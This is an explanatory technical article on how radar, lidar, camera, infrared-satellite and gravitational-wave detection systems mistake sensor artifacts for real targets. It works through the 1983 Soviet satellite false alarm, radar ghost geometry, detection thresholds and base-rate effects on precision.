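# How Learned Classifiers Mistake Sensor Artifacts for Rare Targets

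## The path from a sensor signal to an alarm

A sensor artifact is a pattern in sensor data that comes from reflection, interference, optics or the instrument itself, with no target at the place or time the data indicate. Radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), cameras, infrared satellites and scientific detectors all produce artifacts. Most don't resemble anything in particular, but the ones that cause problems resemble a target signature, the pattern that a real object or event of interest produces in the same data. For example, sunlight flashing off a cloud can look much like the hot exhaust of a rising missile in an infrared image. Many detection systems now tell the two apart with a learned classifier, a program whose rules come from fitting labelled examples. In older systems, engineers wrote the rules by hand. Mistaking an artifact for a target can cause anything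 from needless braking to a false warning of attack.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite early-warning system reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it had reported five launches, none of which had happened. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the control centre south of Moscow. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed what the satellite probably detected, using orbital mechanics, the physics of infrared light and public information.

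The satellites, named Oko (Russian for "eye"), flew long elliptical orbits that carried them high above northern Europe. From there they had an almost edge-on view of the American missile fields, across the rim of the Earth. Forden and colleagues put the height there at about 32,000 km, but Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, gives 39,700 km, which fits the twelve-hour orbit better.

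The edge-on view itself helped prevent false alarms. Once a missile had climbed far enough, it appeared against black space rather than sunlit ground. Sunlight reflected from low clouds or snow had to cross a long stretch of air to reach the satellite. Forden and colleagues believe that the sensors worked in narrow bands near 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb most of that sunlight. Missile exhaust consists mainly of the same two gases, and because it is hot it radiates most strongly in those bands. The absorption also delays detection, because it hides the plume until the missile reaches an altitude of 10 to 15 km at 2.7 micrometres, or 30 to 40 km at 4.3 micrometres.

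By their reconstruction, a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, extended into space, would have met the sun just as the alarm went off. High clouds above Malmstrom would have reflected sunlight to the sensor. Such clouds float above much of the air that absorbs infrared, and near the equinox the alignment could make them reflect light like mirrors instead of scattering it in all directions as usual. The sensor would then have received bright infrared in the expected band and from the expected place. The computers counted launches as one cloud after another reflected the sun.

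Anyone with the orbital data can check the position of the sun, but the clouds are a guess, as Forden and colleagues acknowledge. They find some support in the fact that in 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a backup satellite in geostationary orbit. This gave it a second angle on the missile fields, so that at least one of the two views would be free of reflections at any moment. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) offers better support. It cites a 1993 article in a Russian military-history journal, which reported that a high-level commission found the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. The article predates the reconstruction by seven years, so the role of sunlight seems fairly well established, though the particular clouds remain uncertain.

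The designers had planned for interference from the sun. They chose the viewing angle partly for this reason, and Podvig's history says they also used overlapping orbits, which made it less likely that direct sunlight or cloud reflections would blind every satellite in view at once. But they may have lacked experience of this alignment, which Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* may have been the first since the system entered service the year before.

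Petrov had other evidence besides the alarm. His crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction, which if anything counted in favour of the warning. But the operators could also look at the image from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. Podvig gives Petrov's other reasons: a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, the United States would not start a war with only a few missiles, and the system was new and had raised false alarms before. *Physics Today* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. This can hardly have ruled out an attack, because the radars could see warheads only about halfway through a thirty-minute flight, and a note printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, puts his decision less than five minutes after the alert began.

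According to Podvig, the alarm apparently went up the chain automatically, as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's contribution was to report that it was false. In the popular version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alert to himself, and Forden's earlier account reports him as saying that he refused to pass it on. Podvig also thinks that the higher command posts would probably have recognised the error without Petrov, and that Soviet procedure in any case required waiting for nuclear detonations before a launch order. Forden is more worried, because a glint that produced hundreds of apparent launches would have removed Petrov's best argument, which was that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles. Forden seems right on this point, since that argument could not distinguish a missile plume from a cloud, and the weather just happened to produce five apparent launches.

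As far as any account shows, the system used no learned classifier. Podvig attributes the alarm to a "computer algorithm", and Soviet engineers had begun work on the system in the early 1970s. The case is therefore evidence of a sensing problem, not of a machine-learning failure. Sunlight produced a signal that met the criteria for a launch, and a learned classifier given the same signal would have faced the same difficulty.

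### A modern detection chain

Most detection systems turn measurements into alarms through a similar sequence of steps, although their hardware differs a good deal. The examples here are a car's radar and the American Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites, which watch for missile launches from geostationary orbit.

The path to an alarm starts with a raw measurement. The radar transmits radio waves, records the echoes and computes a grid of cells, each holding the power received from one distance at one relative speed. According to Forden and colleagues, a DSP satellite sweeps a line of roughly 6,000 infrared pixels across the Earth every ten seconds, and each reading covers a square about a kilometre wide.

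Nearly all of these cells and squares contain nothing of interest, so the next step is a detection threshold. The DSP satellite filters out the part of the image that varies slowly from place to place, compares what remains with a preset level, and sends only about half a percent of the data to the ground. The Soviet satellites sent down essentially all their data, which required about fifteen times the data rate but gave engineers a detailed record of what clouds, snow and sunlight look like when no missile is present.

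A fixed level works badly when the background changes, as it does for a radar that turns from open road to a wall of buildings. Many radars therefore use an adaptive threshold called constant false alarm rate, or CFAR. In its simplest form the detector takes the average power Z of N cells near the one under test, skipping the closest in case a target spills into them, and declares a detection if the power in the test cell exceeds αZ. For ordinary receiver noise, the multiplier

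α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

lets noise cross the threshold with probability P in each cell, however strong the noise happens to be. With 16 neighbouring cells and a P of one in a million, α is about 22, so a cell must hold 22 times the average power around it.

Despite its name, CFAR holds constant only the rate at which noise crosses the threshold. It compares the power in a cell with the power in neighbouring cells, regardless of what caused it. An echo that reaches the radar by way of a guardrail is real radio energy concentrated in a few cells, so it can exceed its surroundings as easily as a pedestrian's echo does. The satellite's filter has the same limitation, since a small bright cloud also differs sharply from the squares around it. An artifact that falls among the neighbouring cells also raises Z, which may leave a weak but real target below the threshold.

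The third step groups detections. A truck fills many radar cells, and a clustering program merges them into one candidate with a position, a size and a speed. An artifact that fills several cells becomes a candidate in the same way.

The classifier then takes each candidate, or the patch of data around it, and computes a score for each class it has learned, such as pedestrian, vehicle or background. The earlier steps have removed the easy cases, which were the empty cells and faint noise, and kept whatever was strong and compact. The artifacts that reach the classifier therefore already share some properties with targets. In many camera and lidar systems, a single neural network performs thresholding, grouping and classification together. This makes the steps harder to inspect, but the network still produces scored candidates, and engineers still have to choose the score above which a candidate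 counts as a detection.

A tracker then links candidates from one measurement to the next and usually confirms an object only after several consistent appearances. Comparing successive DSP sweeps is a simple version of this. In the ten seconds between sweeps, a real missile will usually have moved into another square, while most natural false signals will have moved little, so the system removes them. This works well against stationary glints but less well against artifacts that move as a target would, such as the reflection of a moving car.

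The chain ends in a decision that makes a car brake, a screen light up or an officer pick up a telephone. Decision rules often give weight to the number of detections. The Soviet system graded its alarms, and Podvig relates that the first report indicated a launch and the later ones raised the warning to "missile attack". The system had counted five detections with a single cause as separate pieces of evidence.

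### Naming the errors

An artifact appears in the sensor data, while a false alarm is a detection that the system reports when no target is present, like each of the five launches reported to Petrov. A good tracker may discard an artifact before it becomes an alarm, and a false alarm can arise without an artifact. Forden recounts that in June 1980 a single failed computer chip made American command posts display random numbers of attacking missiles, first two, then none, then 200. The officers went back to the raw data and found that the sensors had detected nothing.

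The opposite error is a miss, in which the system fails to report a real target, as when a car's software discards a pedestrian as a reflection. Any step in the chain can cause a miss, and a classifier cannot recover a target that the threshold has already removed.

Precision and recall measure how often these errors occur. Precision is the share of reported detections that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the system reports. Suppose a car passes 100 pedestrians and its system reports 120, of whom 90 are real. Its precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%. A stricter threshold generally raises precision and lowers recall. Precision also depends on how common the targets are, so a figure measured on a test set full of pedestrians may not hold on an empty road. On the night of 26 September 1983, there were no real targets, so the warning system's precision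 was zero and its recall was undefined.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For a classifier trained only on images of clear daytime streets, another such image is in-distribution, while an image of low sun on a wet road is OOD.

The Soviet system had no training data in this sense, but its history offers a parallel. Until early 1981 its satellites followed ground tracks that kept the operational missile fields out of view, and Podvig thinks they were most likely observing test launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Experience with those launches may not have applied to the missile fields in Montana.

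Being out-of-distribution (OOD) is different from being an artifact, so a method that flags unfamiliar inputs will pass some artifacts and reject some targets, even if it works as intended. It can pass a reflection that appears a thousand times in the training data, because that artifact is in-distribution, and it can reject a missile of a new design, because that target may be OOD.

### Noise, harmless objects and deception

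Three other things can set off a detector and are easy to confuse with artifacts. They call for different remedies.

Random noise fluctuates independently from one measurement to the next, so averaging reduces it, and the average of 100 measurements has a tenth of the scatter of one. A reflection stays in place as long as the geometry doesn't change, so averaging makes it stand out more clearly as the noise around it shrinks. The distinction between noise and artifacts is not perfectly sharp. Physicists call the short disturbances in gravitational-wave detectors noise, but many of these have characteristic shapes that recur, so for classification they count as artifacts.

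Some false alarms come from misinterpreting a real but harmless object that the sensor detected correctly. On 25 January 1995 a Russian early-warning radar detected a Black Brant XII, a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues explain why it looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The spent third stage coasted into the radar's view and trailed behind the rocket much as a discarded Trident first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident under second-stage power, and the rocket shed its nosecone at a similar point. They think the radar computers almost certainly raised an alarm.

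A second viewing angle, the remedy for false alarms from sunlit clouds, would only have confirmed that a rocket was there. The operators needed information from outside the sensor. Norway had announced the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached them. The satellites did help by showing that no missiles had risen from the American fields, but this was evidence about the rest of the supposed attack, not about the rocket.

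An opponent can also cause false alarms deliberately. A jammer can transmit false echoes, a decoy can imitate the heat of an engine, and an attacker who knows a classifier well can compute small changes to an image that alter its output. The resulting data may be indistinguishable from an artifact, and some defences work against both. A cloud reaches the angle at which a sensor fails only by chance, so engineers can use records of how often this happens to estimate the rate of false alarms. An opponent can look for that angle and use it repeatedly, so a low failure rate in ordinary operation gives little assurance against deliberate deception.

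## How sensors produce signals that look like targets

A radar system computes an object's position from the delay and direction of an echo, assuming the signal traveled straight to the object and back. Other sensing systems depend on similar assumptions. Camera software treats the light at a pixel as coming from an object in that direction, and a missile-warning system treats a small bright spot in the right infrared band as hot exhaust. Artifacts appear when such an assumption fails. They are most convincing when the rest of the signal is normal, as it often is with radar ghosts, because a real object reflected the signal.

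### Radar and the geometry of ghosts

An automotive radar typically transmits at about 77 GHz, where the wavelength λ is 3.9 mm. If an echo returns after time T with its frequency shifted by f, the range is cT/2, where c is the speed of light, and the radial speed (the speed along the line of sight) is λf/2. A pedestrian walking directly away at 1.5 m/s lowers the frequency by about 770 Hz.

A wall reflects a signal like a mirror if its surface is smooth compared with the wavelength. Otherwise it scatters the signal in all directions. By a common rule of thumb, the Rayleigh criterion, a surface is smooth if its bumps are lower than λ/(8 sin θ), where λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the ray and the surface. At 30° that allows bumps of about 1 mm for the radar, but only about 0.2 micrometres for a lidar at 905 nanometres. A plastered wall therefore often reflects radar like a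 mirror, but almost never reflects lidar that way. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) lists plastered and marble walls, metal containers, parked cars, a guard rail and a concrete kerb as reflecting surfaces in its recordings of pedestrians and cyclists.

Kraus and colleagues describe each path by its order and its type. The order is the number of reflections, so the direct echo, which reflects only off the object, is first-order. A ghost is type-1 if the last reflection is off the object and type-2 if it is off the wall. The radar measures the direction the signal arrives from, so a type-1 ghost appears in the direction of the object and a type-2 ghost in the direction of the wall.

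Suppose the radar is at (0, 0), a flat wall runs along the line y = 3 m, and a pedestrian at (10, 0) is walking directly away from the radar at 1.5 m/s. The pedestrian's mirror image is at (10, 6), as far behind the wall as she is in front of it. The straight line from the radar to the image crosses the wall at (5, 3), where the signal reflects. That point is √(5² + 3²) = 5.83 m from both the radar and the pedestrian, so the indirect path is 11.66 m long. This equals the straight distance from the radar to the image, √(10² + 6²).

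The third-order type-2 ghost comes from a signal that takes the indirect route both ways. The signal travels 23.32 m and arrives from the direction of (5, 3), which is 31° to the side. The system halves the distance and puts an object 11.66 m away in that direction, at (10, 6), where the mirror image is. If the pedestrian is at distance x along her line, the indirect route has length L = √(x² + 36) and grows at (x/L) × 1.5 m/s. At x = 10, this gives a radial speed of 1.29 m/s.

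The second-order ghosts come from signals that take the direct route one way and the indirect route the other. Their range is half the round-trip distance, (10 + 11.66)/2 = 10.83 m, and their radial speed is the average of the rates for the two routes, (1.5 + 1.29)/2 = 1.39 m/s. If the signal reflects off the wall on the way out, it returns directly from the pedestrian, so the ghost appears straight ahead at (10.83, 0). If it reflects off the wall on the way back, the ghost appears 31° to the side, at 10.83 × (cos 31°, sin 31°) = (9.29, 5.57).

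| Echo | Path | Range | Apparent position | Radial speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | radar, pedestrian, radar | 10.00 m | (10, 0) | 1.50 m/s |
| Second-order, type-1 | radar, wall, pedestrian, radar | 10.83 m | (10.83, 0) | 1.39 m/s |
| Second-order, type-2 | radar, pedestrian, wall, radar | 10.83 m | (9.29, 5.57) | 1.39 m/s |
| Third-order, type-2 | radar, wall, pedestrian, wall, radar | 11.66 m | (10, 6) | 1.29 m/s |

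*Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (Kopp, Kellner and colleagues, 2021) gives general formulas that produce the same numbers and cites experiments that confirmed the distances and angles. *RISE* (2025), a method for mapping a room with a stationary radar, describes the same pattern but calls the two-bounce ghosts first-order. It also includes a ghost produced when the signal reflects off the person, the wall and the person again. In the example, the detour to the wall and back adds 6 m to the direct round trip of 20 m, so this ghost would appear straight ahead at 13 m.

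The third-order type-2 ghost is the hardest to recognise. A real pedestrian at (10, 6), walking parallel to the wall at 1.5 m/s, would produce the same range, direction and radial speed, both now and at every later moment. Measuring these quantities more precisely therefore cannot distinguish the ghost from a real pedestrian. *Automotive Radar Operation in Multipath and NLOS Urban Scenarios*, a lecture abstract from the engineering society IEEE AESS, warns that indirect echoes can be indistinguishable from real ones, and the geometry confirms this for a flat, stationary wall.

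Other evidence may show that the detection is a ghost. It lies 3 m behind a wall, but the system can use this only if it has data on the wall's location. If the reflecting surface is a guard rail, a real pedestrian could be behind it, because there may well be a pavement or another lane there. The ghost also moves in step with a real pedestrian on the near side, but this helps only when the radar detects both. Kraus and colleagues point out that a third-order type-2 ghost can appear when the object itself is out of sight, in which case the ghost is evidence of a real person but appears in the wrong place.

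The third-order ghost is also weaker than a real pedestrian's echo. If the wall reflects half the power that hits it, and the pedestrian reflects equally well in every direction, the ghost has a quarter of the power that a real pedestrian at (10, 6) would return. But a smaller person there might return equally little power.

Second-order ghosts are less consistent. *Detection of Ghost Targets for Automotive Radar in the Presence of Multipath* (2023) explains that their signal leaves the radar in one direction and arrives from another, whereas on the direct path the two angles are equal. Many car radars with several transmitting antennas rely on the two angles being equal to measure angle more precisely. In the example, the type-1 ghost looks like a second person walking 0.83 m ahead of the pedestrian. The radars that Kraus and colleagues used can separate objects 0.15 m apart in range and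 0.087 m/s apart in speed, so they could separate this pair easily by range but only just by speed. As she walks away from the radar, the gap shrinks to 0.3 m at 30 m and 0.15 m at 60 m, where the ghost begins to merge with her.

When the car is moving, a stationary object can produce second-order ghosts that appear to move. To decide whether an object is moving, the system subtracts the car's own speed in the direction of the detection, but for a second-order ghost that direction is wrong for half the signal's journey. Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s alongside the same wall, with a stationary sign gantry 10 m ahead. The direct route shortens at 20 m/s and the indirect route at 17.1 m/s, so both second-order ghosts approach at the average, 18.6 m/s. A stationary object straight ahead would approach at 20 m/s, so the system calculates that the ghost there is moving away at 1.4 m/s, about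 walking pace. A stationary object in the direction of the other ghost, towards the wall, would approach at 17.1 m/s, so the system calculates that this ghost is coming closer at 1.4 m/s.

Kopp and colleagues describe two other common paths. The signal can bounce between the car carrying the radar and the vehicle in front, which roughly doubles both the measured distance and the measured relative speed. A vehicle 20 m ahead and pulling away at 2 m/s would produce a ghost 40 m ahead, pulling away at 4 m/s. The signal can also bounce several times beneath a truck before it returns. This lengthens the path but hardly changes the measured speed, so detections appear behind the truck and seem to travel with it.

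Moving objects produce more ghosts than stationary ones. According to Kraus and colleagues, this is because motion shifts an echo away from the frequency of the stationary background, so there is less background signal around it and it passes the adaptive threshold more easily.

Kopp and colleagues used a mass-produced radar to record 2,390 measurements in ordinary traffic outside towns. Of the detections that appeared to move at 0.5 m/s or more, 90.12% matched no moving object, 7.99% matched one, and the rest were ambiguous. The 90.12% includes noise and interference from other radars as well as ghosts. It is also a share of individual detections before any grouping or tracking, so it does not mean that nine in ten of the objects a car reports are false.

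Kraus and colleagues' recordings isolate the ghosts better, but they were staged with a parked car and one person walking or cycling near a reflecting surface. They contain about 317,000 direct detections of the main pedestrians and 66,000 ghost detections of the kinds in the example. Third-order ghosts were about as common as either type of second-order ghost, even though their signal reflects off the wall twice. Among groups of at least three detections, which are the ones likely to reach a classifier, there were 8,253 ghosts and 17,502 real pedestrians. Ghosts seem to be common near a reflecting wall, though a car on an open road would encounter far fewer.

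### Lidar

Glass is the usual mirror for lidar. When a laser pulse hits a window, a little of the light reflects, strikes a pedestrian on the near side, and returns via the glass. The lidar then places the pedestrian behind the window, at the position of their mirror image. Radar's third-order type-2 ghost results from the same path. A scanning lidar usually receives light only from the direction it fired in, so it produces few second-order ghosts.

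Ordinary window glass reflects about 8% of the light that hits it head-on. After two reflections, only about 0.6% of the light (0.08²) remains, so lidar ghosts are faint, and a less sensitive instrument would miss many of them. Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) note in *Ghost-FWL* that recent lidars are sensitive enough to detect objects farther away, and that this sensitivity also makes ghosts more common.

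Ikeda and colleagues' dataset contains 24,412 labelled frames from ten indoor and outdoor scenes, with the glass 3 to 20 m away. Most lidars keep only the strongest returns from each pulse, but theirs recorded the full waveform, meaning the brightness of the returning light in steps of about a nanosecond. To label the returns, they added together about 50 frames from each viewpoint, which suppressed random noise but strengthened the ghosts along with the real objects. They compared the result with a three-dimensional map and labelled a return as a ghost if it lay behind the glass and more than half a metre from anything on the map.

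They also tested how often a standard object detector mistakes such ghosts for pedestrians, using 102 frames recorded near glass walls and building entrances. The detector reported 75.8% of the ghosts as pedestrians with default processing, which keeps the two strongest returns, and 67.9% with the three strongest. The test set is small, and these figures don't measure how often a car would encounter a ghost. A person's reflection in glass has the person's size and shape, with left and right exchanged, so it is not surprising that a detector trained on shapes accepts it. In the waveform, the ghost is fainter than a real person at that distance would be, and the same pulse often produces an earlier return from the glass.

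Other lidar artifacts occur when the sensor receives too much light, or light it did not emit. Road signs and number plates are retroreflectors, which send light back towards its source and so look far brighter than ordinary surfaces. The excess light can scatter inside the instrument and spill into neighbouring detector elements, an effect known as blooming. Blooming surrounds the sign with a halo of points at about the same distance, which can look like a larger solid object. Reflections from a retroreflector can also be strong enough to survive several bounces and produce ghosts.

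Crosstalk occurs when a lidar detects a pulse from another lidar and treats it as an echo of its own pulse. The apparent distance depends only on the timing between the two instruments. If they are not synchronised, the false point usually jumps in range from one pulse to the next, unlike a solid object. Crosstalk between channels of the same lidar is harder to notice, because the channels share a clock and the false points can stay in place. Ikeda and colleagues studied only glass in clear weather, so their figures don't cover retroreflectors, blooming or crosstalk.

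### Cameras

A camera measures brightness and colour by direction, and software infers the rest from appearance. Lens flare can add bright shapes that don't match any object in the scene. *Disentangle Nighttime Lens Flares* (2025) distinguishes the glow that scattered light makes around a lamp from the separate ghosts that form when light reflects between lens elements. Dirt on the lens adds to the scattering. A ghost forms when light reflects off two glass surfaces before reaching the sensor. A lens with six separate elements has twelve surfaces, so 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs of surfaces could each produce a ghost.

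If an anti-reflection coating lets each surface reflect only 0.5% of the light, a ghost formed by two reflections keeps 0.005², or one part in 40,000. The sun's disc is about 46,000 times as bright as a white wall in full sunlight, because the disc is only half a degree across while the wall scatters the light it receives over a hemisphere. A sharply focused ghost of the sun could therefore look roughly as bright as the wall, although most ghosts are out of focus and dimmer. At night, a ghost of a headlamp may have the colour and roundness of a real lamp.

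In a symmetrical lens, the ghosts lie on a straight line through the light source and the centre of the image. They vanish if something blocks the source. When the camera turns, they shift in a way that no fixed object would, but a single frame can't show this movement.

The flare dataset *FlareX* (2025) contains 9,500 flare templates of 95 types and 3,000 pairs of computer-rendered images, some set by day and others by night. It shows how varied flare can be, but because the images are synthetic, they cannot show how often flare affects a camera on the road. Earlier collections were narrower. *SLCFormer* (2025), a flare-removal method, criticises one of them because all its real flares were captured under the same conditions, and credits a later one, Flare7K++, with adding real flares from contaminated lenses.

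Glare mostly causes misses. Low sun can saturate part of the image or spread stray light over it, reducing the contrast between a pedestrian and the background. Glare can also cause false alarms when patches of wet road look as bright as lamps.

Reflected images are more deceptive than flare because they contain all the visual detail of a real object. A shop window or the polished side of a bus can show a complete person with natural colours and gait. The reflection swaps left and right, which would be obvious in text but hardly noticeable in a pedestrian. Its surroundings can distinguish it from a real person: a window frame cuts it off, objects behind the glass show through it, or it stands where there is no ground. A single camera doesn't measure distance, and a pair of cameras, like lidar, would measure the distance to the mirror image.

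### Sunlight in infrared satellites

A missile plume is much smaller than the kilometre-wide square that one satellite reading covers, so the satellite records it as a bright point with no shape. Anything else that is small and bright enough in the same band produces a similar reading.

Sunlit clouds usually don't look like targets, because they scatter light in all directions. Specular, or mirror-like, reflection sends it in one direction. A diffuse white cloud is about 46,000 times dimmer than the sun's disc, whereas a perfect mirror at the right angle would look as bright as the disc. If a thousandth of the cloud in one square acted as a perfect mirror, it would send the satellite 46 times as much light as the rest of the cloud. Real clouds reflect less than this, because water and ice reflect only a few per cent of the light that hits them head-on. But they reflect much more at grazing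 angles, which occur when a satellite looks across the edge of the Earth with the sun low beyond it, as in the reconstruction of the 1983 alarm.

The choice of infrared band is a compromise, as it was on the Soviet satellites. In a band that the atmosphere absorbs more strongly, less sunlight reflected from low clouds reaches the satellite, but the satellite also detects a missile later. Forden's *SBIRS* (2008), an Arms Control Wonk blog post about the American satellites that succeeded DSP, shows that even low clouds can look bright at certain sun and viewing angles.

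The post examines an SBIRS satellite image of a rocket launch in California in November 2006. Low clouds near the edge of the Earth are considerably brighter than the clouds in another SBIRS image, taken at local noon in June 2008. Forden attributes this to specular reflection, with the sun, the clouds and the satellite almost in line. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because the 2006 image combines several hundred seconds of data. This exaggerates the clouds, which stay in place while the rocket moves from pixel to pixel.

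A cloud can normally be distinguished from a missile because it stays in place. Forden suggests an exception, in which a storm front crosses the edge of the Earth at an angle and the sun lights one thundercloud after another. Each glint would be stationary, but together they could resemble a track. He thinks frequent images make this less likely, because the false track would have to match a missile's at more points, and he guesses that SBIRS takes at least one image a second. He doesn't estimate how often such events occur, but he argues that a system operating for years will encounter things nobody expected.

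Reflected sunlight and hot exhaust gases also have different spectra. In a neighbouring band that the air doesn't absorb, the sunlight would be brighter, while the gases radiate much less. A sensor that measures only one band cannot detect this difference.

### Glitches in gravitational-wave detectors

A gravitational wave slightly stretches and squeezes space as it passes. The two LIGO detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, use lasers to compare the lengths of two 4 km arms, and can register a difference smaller than 10⁻¹⁸ m. When two black holes or neutron stars spiral together, the signal rises in frequency and strength until they merge. To a first approximation, the time left once the signal has reached a frequency f is

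τ = (5/256) (GM/c³)^(−5/3) (πf)^(−8/3)

where G is the gravitational constant and M, the chirp mass, is a particular combination of the two masses. Starting from 30 Hz, two neutron stars of 1.4 solar masses each take about 54 seconds to merge. Two black holes of 50 solar masses each take about 0.14 seconds. Heavy pairs also merge at lower frequencies, so the detector records only their last few cycles.

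A blip glitch is a burst of noise that lasts about 10 milliseconds and spreads over roughly 100 Hz. *Improved Binary Black Hole Search Discriminator* (Ghosh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) explains how a blip can look like a merger. Search programs compare the data with templates, which are calculated waveforms for mergers of different masses, and report a candidate when the match is strong enough. A blip has little in common with a 54-second sweep, but it can match the template of a heavy merger well because that template is so short.

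Tomtes and koi fish are glitches related to blips. Tomtes are lower in frequency and somewhat longer, and koi fish have extra structure on either side that looks like fins. Ghosh and colleagues studied 100 glitches from each of four such classes and found that three basic waveforms accounted for over 80% of the power in each class. Glitches of one class therefore resemble each other closely. Their times, phases and strengths distinguish them from real waves, which pass through both detectors and must produce signals consistent with a single source. There is no reason to expect a blip at one detector to have a match at the other.

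Nobody knows what causes most blips. *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts in the first part of the fourth LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA observing run* (2025) reports that investigators compared the times of blips with vibrations along the beam tubes, cosmic-ray strikes and readings from environmental monitors, but did not find the cause. A small fraction coincided with computer timing errors. The rate at Livingston still fell from 3.47 an hour in the third observing run, which ended in 2020, to 0.87 an hour in the first part of the fourth.

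Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues (2026) report more recent blip rates for Hanford in *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts of the Fourth Observing Run*. The rate was 1.68 an hour in the third run and 1.24, 1.13 and 0.84 in the successive parts of the fourth, which ended in November 2025. They attribute the improvement in the last two parts to better feedback control, so engineers can apparently reduce blips without understanding them. A classifier trained on glitches counted the blips, so its mistakes affect these rates.

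Scattered-light glitches are much better understood. A mirror in the detector scatters a little laser light, which reflects off a nearby surface and rejoins the main beam, a form of multipath inside the instrument. *Scattered light noise at LIGO Livingston Observatory during O4* (Nandi, Effler and colleagues, 2026) shows how slow ground motion, at 0.1 to 0.5 Hz, produces noise at 10 to 40 Hz, frequencies used in the search for mergers.

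If the surface moves by a distance x, the phase of the stray light changes by 4πx/λ, and the noise is proportional to the sine of that change. For movements much smaller than the wavelength, the noise has the same low frequency as the ground's motion. LIGO's laser wavelength is about a thousandth of a millimetre. When the surface moves at least that far, the sine can run through several cycles during one slow swing, so the noise has a higher frequency, f = 2nv/λ, where v is the speed of the surface and n is the number of times the light bounces between surface and mirror. With n = 1, this is the formula for the frequency shift in a car's radar, and frequencies of 10 to 40 Hz correspond to speeds of about 5 to 20 micrometres per second.

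As the surface speeds up, slows down and turns back, the frequency rises and falls, so a plot of frequency against time shows a row of arches, whereas a merger's frequency only rises. The arches also appear in an auxiliary light sensor and occur more often when the ground moves more. Over about a month in late 2024, the rate of the stronger glitches correlated with ground motion at 0.73 in one frequency band and 0.64 in another. Scattered light therefore resembles a merger less closely than a blip does, but it can still trigger a search or hide a real signal.

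In 2025 engineers at Livingston fitted baffles close to the mirrors to block stray light and improved the seismic isolation of one optical table. Nandi and colleagues found that a group of weaker glitches around 20 Hz then disappeared. The stronger glitches became rarer and fainter, though less so when the ground moved at frequencies above 0.3 Hz. They had not identified the surface that caused the stronger glitches, and their best candidate, a set of baffles near the beam splitter, didn't reproduce the noise exactly. In their models, stray light could produce the noise with only a few parts in ten billion to a few parts in a billion of the main beam's amplitude, so several surfaces may be responsible.

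Glitch rates also depend on which glitches are counted and how the data are processed. Malz and Veitch (2025), in *Joint inference for gravitational wave signals and glitches*, put the rate for all kinds at about one a minute, and add that around 20% of the signals detected in the third observing run contained glitches that analysts had to deal with. *Analysis of LIGO glitches during the first part of the fourth LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA observing run* (2025) counts only glitches at least ten times as strong as the noise, and finds about 31 an hour at Livingston. Glanzer and colleagues found about 9,000 more glitches in a cleaned version of the Livingston data for October 2024 than in the standard version, mainly because the cleaning removed steady tones that had hidden scattered light.

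### Copied and revealing features

The features in the last column can serve as checks, provided that the system measures them.

| Artifact | Features it copies | Features that give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: third-order type-2 ghost | Range, direction, radial speed and movement of a real object | Lies behind a reflecting surface; moves in step with a real object; weaker echo |
| Radar: second-order ghosts | Plausible range and speed; the type-1 ghost also has the object's direction | Signal leaves and arrives at different angles; stationary objects seem to move when the car does |
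| Radar: bounce off the car carrying it | Direction of the vehicle ahead; steady movement | About twice the distance and relative speed of a nearer detection |
| Lidar: ghost in glass | Size, shape and movement of a person | Mirror image behind glass; faint; conflicts with a map |
| Lidar: blooming | Solid surface at a steady distance | Halo around a very bright retroreflector, at the same distance |
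| Lidar: crosstalk | Sharp return at a definite distance | Distance usually jumps between pulses if the source is another lidar |
| Camera: lens-flare ghost | Brightness, colour and roundness of a lamp | In line with a light source and the image centre; vanishes when something blocks the source |
| Camera: reflected image | Full appearance and movement of a person | Left and right exchanged; cut off by a frame; no ground beneath it |
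| Infrared satellite: sunlit cloud | Small, bright point in the expected band and place | Sun, cloud and satellite in line; little movement; spectrum of sunlight; absent from a second angle |
| Gravitational waves: blip | Duration and frequency range of a heavy merger | No matching signal in the other detector |
| Gravitational waves: scattered light | Frequencies in the range of a merger | Repeated arches; follows ground motion; appears in auxiliary sensors |

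## Why most alarms are false when targets are rare

A classifier can reject nearly every artifact and still raise mostly false alarms, because artifacts may outnumber targets by hundreds or thousands to one. Suppose a classifier receives one real target and 1,200 artifacts. If it accepts the target and 1% of the artifacts, it raises 13 alarms, 12 of them false. Its precision is 1/13, or about 8%, even though it classified 99% of the candidates correctly.

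### From base rate to precision

Precision depends on recall, r, and on two other numbers. The base rate, π, is the share of candidates that come from real targets, and the false-alarm probability, f, is the probability that the classifier accepts a candidate that does not. Out of N candidates, πN are real, and the classifier accepts rπN of them. It also accepts f(1 − π)N of the others, so

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

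This is a case of Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is often easier to use in the form of odds:

precision/(1 − precision) = [π/(1 − π)] × (r/f)

The first factor on the right is the odds that a candidate is real before the classifier examines it. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the classifier is to accept a target than a non-target. For half the alarms to be real, this ratio must equal the number of non-targets per target among the candidates. Recall cannot exceed 1, so once it is high, only a lower false-positive rate, f, can raise precision much further.

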